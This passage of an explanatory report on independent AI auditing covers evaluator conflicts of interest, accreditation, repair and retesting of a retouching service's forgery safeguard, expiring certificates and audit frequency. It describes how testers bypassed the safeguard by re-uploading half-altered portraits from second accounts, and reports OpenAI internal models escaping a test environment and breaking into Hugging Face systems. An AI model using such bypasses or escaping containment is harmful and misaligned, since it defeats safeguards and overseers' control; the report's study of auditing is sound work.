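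In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) looks for gaps in AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. Transluce plans to use the standard to document its conditions at OpenAI. Bak-Coleman argues that the standard's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that its rules let donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He also argues that it can't address evaluators' hope of future access. In his invented example, a man leaves an AI company he co-founded, gives his shares to his sister, and evaluates the company with money from their father's charity. During the evaluation, his sister offers him a job.

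The example is extreme, and gaps in a rule don't show that any evaluator has softened a report. METR published its disagreement with Anthropic although it presumably wants to return. But the gaps are easy to close, at least by disclosure. For example, Mowshowitz relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Readers of Goodfire's findings should know about this, whichever way they think it affects Goodfire's independence.

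Working inside the company creates a less visible conflict. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who get a desk and a badge and join the Friday drinks come to see the staff as friends. Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating auditors would reduce this risk, but new auditors take time to learn how the company works.

### Too few auditors

Chiodo also argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because nobody can audit a role they don't understand. This may be too strict for a retouching website, where one good tester could cover most of the system. Auditing a frontier developer this way would require a large team of people whom AI companies also want to hire.

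Several safeguards for independence make the shortage of auditors worse. Barring evaluators from working at a second company for a year leaves fewer people available for other audits. A long waiting period before former employees may audit a company excludes many of the people who best know how its systems work. Brundage and colleagues suggest that smaller auditors subcontract or form consortia, so that one organisation might supply experts on cyberattacks and another experts on governance.

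### Accreditation and an overseer of auditors

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships, that standard terms of engagement stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between AI companies and audit firms. They also want the field to urgently explore other ways of paying auditors. For example, retouching companies could all pay into a fund whose managers choose the auditor, so that no company could dismiss an auditor for a bad report.

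One proposal is an accreditation programme with several tiers and separate endorsements for specialties. The separate endorsements could matter a great deal for malicious use, because an auditor who is excellent at finding break-ins may not know how a forger would use an image editor. Under the same proposal, governments would legally protect researchers and auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice.

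A non-profit "auditor of auditors" would oversee the auditors, with standards approved by the government. It would be modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit listed companies. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, so auditors would have something to lose by being too lenient as well as by being too strict.

How well this works will depend on what the overseer can check. The overseer could repeat a sample of an auditor's requests for nude pictures and compare the success rates, but it has no equally direct way to check a judgement that a company's managers take misuse seriously, or that a new model is unlikely to escape its developers' control.

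## Repair, retesting and the expiry of audit results

Suppose the red team at the portrait-retouching service finds that beginners can turn one person's face into another's in 60 of 100 trials. After the audit report arrives, the company has to decide who will repair this fault and by when, and what customers may do until it is repaired.

### From finding to repair

Each finding needs a deadline and a named owner with the authority and money to fix it. For developers of the most advanced models, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends making a senior employee formally accountable for the response. It also recommends that the developer publish a plan stating which recommendations it will adopt, report its progress periodically, and take serious or unresolved concerns to its board. The retouching company can keep a shorter record that names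 its head of engineering as the owner and sets a six-week deadline.

The company should consider suspending the function that reshapes faces, because six weeks is a long time to leave a forgery tool running. If the function earns €20,000 a year, a six-week suspension would cost about €2,300.

The auditor and the company also need to agree on what would count as a repair. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for licensed outside bodies that check AI systems. Under these rules, the evaluator describes each serious problem and the evidence that would show the company has solved it. The company can then act or dispute the finding with reasons. A separate panel of evaluators considers technical disputes, and anything unresolved stays visible in the record.

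At the retouching service, the agreed standard might be that no more than 15 of 100 new forgery attempts succeed and that the service wrongly refuses no more than 1% of ordinary edits. The auditor should not sell the company the repair, because an auditor who had designed the safeguard would have a reason to pass it. Kalkar and colleagues would forbid such sales.

### Retesting the safeguard against forgery

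The company rents a face-comparison program that checks every finished portrait against the customer's first upload and blocks the portrait if the two seem to show different people.

The simplest retest repeats the 60 sequences of edits that worked before. Some would fail on a second try even if nothing had changed, so the auditor also repeats them on the old version. There, 48 of the 60 succeed again, compared with only two when the safeguard is on.

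That is good evidence that the old sequences no longer work, but the developers had seen those sequences and could have adjusted the program until it caught them. The auditor therefore gives ten new beginners fresh portraits of volunteers and tells them how the safeguard works, since people would soon be able to read this on a web forum. They succeed in 31 of 100 attempts. Most of them download a half-altered portrait and upload it again from a second account, so that the program compares the final face with one they have already changed.

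The company responds by making the service recognise pictures it has produced. This works for only thirty days, because the photo store then deletes them, so a forger can get around the check by waiting a month.

New attempts now succeed 9 times in 100. But the safeguard also blocks customers who want to remove a beard or heavy make-up, and it wrongly refuses 52 of 1,000 ordinary edits. At 5,000 edits a day, that is about 260 wrongful refusals daily. The company makes the comparison less strict, and the auditor tests again.

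| Version | Old sequences that still work | New forgery attempts that work | Ordinary edits wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 48 of 60 | 60 of 100 | 2 of 1,000 |
| Comparison with the first upload | 2 of 60 | 31 of 100 | 50 of 1,000 |
| The same, and recognises its own pictures | 1 of 60 | 9 of 100 | 52 of 1,000 |
| The same, with a less strict comparison | 3 of 60 | 14 of 100 | 10 of 1,000 |

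The last version narrowly meets the agreed standard. With 14 successes in 100 attempts, the 95% confidence interval is about 8% to 22%, so the true rate could be above 15%. The auditor reports that range and the refusal rate for the same version, and the chief executive signs a record accepting the remaining risk.

Kalkar and colleagues also want retests to check whether a repair has broken something related. For example, if the developers sent every portrait that passed the face comparison straight to the customer, they might bypass the nudity filter. The auditor should repeat the nudity tests even though nobody meant to change that filter.

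### Whether companies act on outside findings

The retouching company in this example cooperates. Casper, Singh, Kamachee and Raedler studied public records to find out how often real AI companies do. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, published their study, *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, on 18 November 2026.

The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models and classified 211 as adverse, meaning that each was an empirical result about an identifiable model or developer and might be a credible safety hazard under the developers' own published frameworks. They had also set criteria for significant risk in advance, and 179 findings met them.

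A company's action counted as a response only if it was specific and proportionate to the finding, and the company documented it publicly and attributed it explicitly. Changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access could qualify. The researchers found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings (86%). They found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

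The 86% of significant findings with no documented response may include faults that companies repaired quietly or announced as fixed without crediting the evaluator, so it does not measure how many findings companies ignored. If companies had silently fixed half of these 154 findings, they would have acted on 57% of the significant findings instead of 14%. Nobody can tell from public evidence whether the real figure is near either of these.

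The sample also leaves out weaknesses that evaluators reported only in private. Some of the better-documented repairs began with private reports, including fixes that OpenAI and Anthropic made after tests by the British and American government institutes. And companies had less than four months to respond to findings from August 2026 before the study came out. On the other hand, a documented safeguard may not have worked, so the 25 findings with a response weren't necessarily all repaired.

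Casper also co-wrote the proposals by Charnock and colleagues and by Brundage and colleagues, both of which call for more outside scrutiny. The strict definition of a response may reflect that outlook, but it is reasonable for outsiders to use, because a customer deciding whether to rely on a model cannot count undisclosed repairs.

The Belfer Center researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They conclude that formal mechanisms for response, repair, verification and follow-up could make companies respond more consistently. This is plausible, although a comparison of institutions can't show how much difference such mechanisms would make in AI. At a minimum, they would produce better records. The retouching company could publish one line for each finding, with the repair date, the retest date and the result.

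### Results that lapse

Eleven weeks after the final retest, the retouching service switches to a new image model without changing the safeguard. The new model can make a face look like somebody else's while barely changing the measurements that the comparison program uses. In another 100 attempts, beginners succeed 38 times.

The audit report is still accurate about the old version, but it would badly mislead a recruitment agency that reads it now. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore limit each finding to the version, uses, users and conditions that the evaluator examined, and require a new review after an update. They would not let a company apply the finding to a whole brand or family of models.

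Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification", in which a certificate lists the assumptions behind it and the changes that would require a new evaluation. The company keeps a current record of those assumptions and warns the auditor about planned changes. If an important assumption fails, the certificate is suspended or downgraded until someone reviews it. A certificate can also have a fixed expiry date. Similarly, in aviation, an organisation that no longer meets the requirements after a change must apply to amend its approval.

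For the retouching service, the certificate might state that the forgery result holds for one version of the image model, one setting of the face comparison, and beginners with €100 to spend. These changes would end or suspend parts of it:

| Change | Example | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The service switches to a new image model | Forgery, nudity and wrongful refusals |
| New tool | Customers can turn a portrait into a short video | Every misuse on the auditor's list, using video |
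| New user group | School photographers join, so many sitters are children | The list of misuses, the threat model and the filters |
| Incident | A bank traces a forged identity card to the service | The forger's route, and how the company missed it |
| New abuse pattern | Forty new accounts upload the same face in a week | Account checks and the forgery safeguard |

Abuse patterns can change while a system stays the same. In an example from Gomez and colleagues, Anthropic reported in August 2025 that people were still closely directing the cyberattacks they used its model for. By November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which the AI did most of the work. A likelihood estimate made in August would have been out of date within three months.

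Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI auditing, unlike financial auditing, has no agreed threshold for how large a change must be before it matters, and they warn auditors against overreacting. A company might delay a better nudity filter if every change cancelled its certificate, but if only a new model counted, it could weaken the face comparison and remain certified.

One solution is to agree on a short test in advance. After each small update, the retouching company could repeat the 100 forgery attempts and 1,000 ordinary edits, and the audit result would lapse only if either figure failed to meet the agreed standard. A new function, such as video, should trigger a review whatever the short test shows, because the old tests don't cover it.

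### Reviews after an incident

A review after an incident goes faster if the company and the auditor have already agreed on access. Charnock and colleagues describe an investigation in July and August 2026 by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. OpenAI's internal models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Better terms agreed beforehand could have solved the access problem, though probably not the shortage of people.

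### What automated monitoring can cover

Software can detect many changes sooner than an auditor. At the retouching service, software could check every hour whether the image model's files and the filter settings match the tested version. It could also raise an alarm if refusals suddenly fall or many new accounts upload the same face.

The company could also keep testing the safeguard. Suppose a script makes 20 forgery attempts a day with volunteers' portraits and succeeds 14% of the time with the old image model and 38% with the new one. If an alarm sounds whenever seven or more attempts succeed in a day, the company has about a 69% chance of noticing the change on the first day and a 90% chance within two days. The old model would trigger a false alarm about once every two months.

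The script needs a separate check for whether a face has been changed, because the program that missed a forgery would probably miss it again. People also have to review a sample of that check's results. Gomez and colleagues cite a warning that this can lead to an "infinite regress", since each automated check needs another check. In practice, an auditor can stop once the remaining errors are too small to change the decision.

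Scripts mostly repeat known attacks. They would not have included uploading a half-altered portrait from a second account, as the beginners did, and they cannot determine whether a support worker was right to dismiss a woman's complaint. Brundage and colleagues would therefore reserve automated monitoring for things that change quickly, such as settings and patterns of use, and review releases and incidents as they happen. They suggest auditing slower-moving matters, such as governance and safety culture, once or twice a year.

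### Annual audits and the pace of releases

Illinois will require annual audits of large frontier developers. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would require an assessment every six months, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Both intervals are long compared with the time between new models.

*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026), by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, covers Google's fourth model in seven weeks, or roughly one every two weeks. Releases were slower in the preceding months, but Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) still implies about one a month for Google's smaller models alone. Axios' *Google updates Gemini with faster Flash model* (2026) reports that one of them came three weeks after the previous update.

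One company's releases during a busy autumn are a poor basis for predicting a whole year's releases. Gomez and colleagues used an older industry figure of one major release about every 110 days. Even at that pace, a developer would release about three major models between annual audits.

Faster auditing helps, but developers can still release new models before an audit ends. Gomez and colleagues describe "rapid assurance" reviews that take six to eight weeks and give limited assurance. An auditor who started such a review when the first of Google's four models came out would have finished around the time the fourth was released.

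Counting releases can exaggerate how quickly audit results expire, because a new model doesn't always replace an old one. A Google slide that software developer Willison reproduces on his weblog shows three Gemini 4 models offered side by side for different kinds of work. An audit of one, Gemini 4 Carbon, could stay valid for customers who kept using it, as long as its safeguards and other conditions stayed the same. The audit would provide little evidence about the faster Gemini 4 Hydrogen, despite the shared name.

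The count can also understate the problem, since a company can change its filters without releasing a model. Releases also don't follow a fixed schedule. Google had promised a larger model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, for June 2026, but Fortune reported in early September that Google still had not released it. An auditor who had reserved June to test the model could not have tested it then.

### The cost of frequent audits

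Frequent audits require staff time as well as the auditor's fee. The engineers who answer questions and collect documents are often the ones who would otherwise be repairing faults. Gomez and colleagues warn of "assurance fatigue" when audits come too often, and Charnock and colleagues accept that audits may slow or displace other work. Charnock and colleagues suggest using standard contracts and having a member of staff coordinate each review, which would reduce the burden but not remove it.

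They nevertheless want continuous assessment of frontier developers, with detailed public reports at least every three months, and treat periodic reviews as a temporary substitute. This seems justified for companies whose models could cause very serious harm and may change within weeks, but it would be excessive for a retouching website.

Suppose a full audit of the website costs €10,000 and the company updates its image model twelve times a year. Repeating the full audit after each update would cost €120,000 a year, or 6% of the company's €2 million turnover. Repeating only the tests that the update affects might cost €1,500 each time, or €18,000 a year.

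If the company waits for the next annual audit instead, the damage depends on when the update happens and how many people try to exploit it. Suppose 50 beginners a month attempt a forgery, and an update raises their success rate from 14% to 38% nine months before the audit. They would produce 108 more forged portraits over those nine months. If offices accept one in five, that means about 22 more false identity cards, which one €1,500 retest could have prevented.

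Somebody has to pay for the retest, and the company may prefer not to know the result. Kalkar and colleagues propose that AI companies pay into a fund with a reserve for retests and incident reviews. Neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto spending from the reserve. The evaluators need this limit too, because a retest might show that their first audit was wrong.
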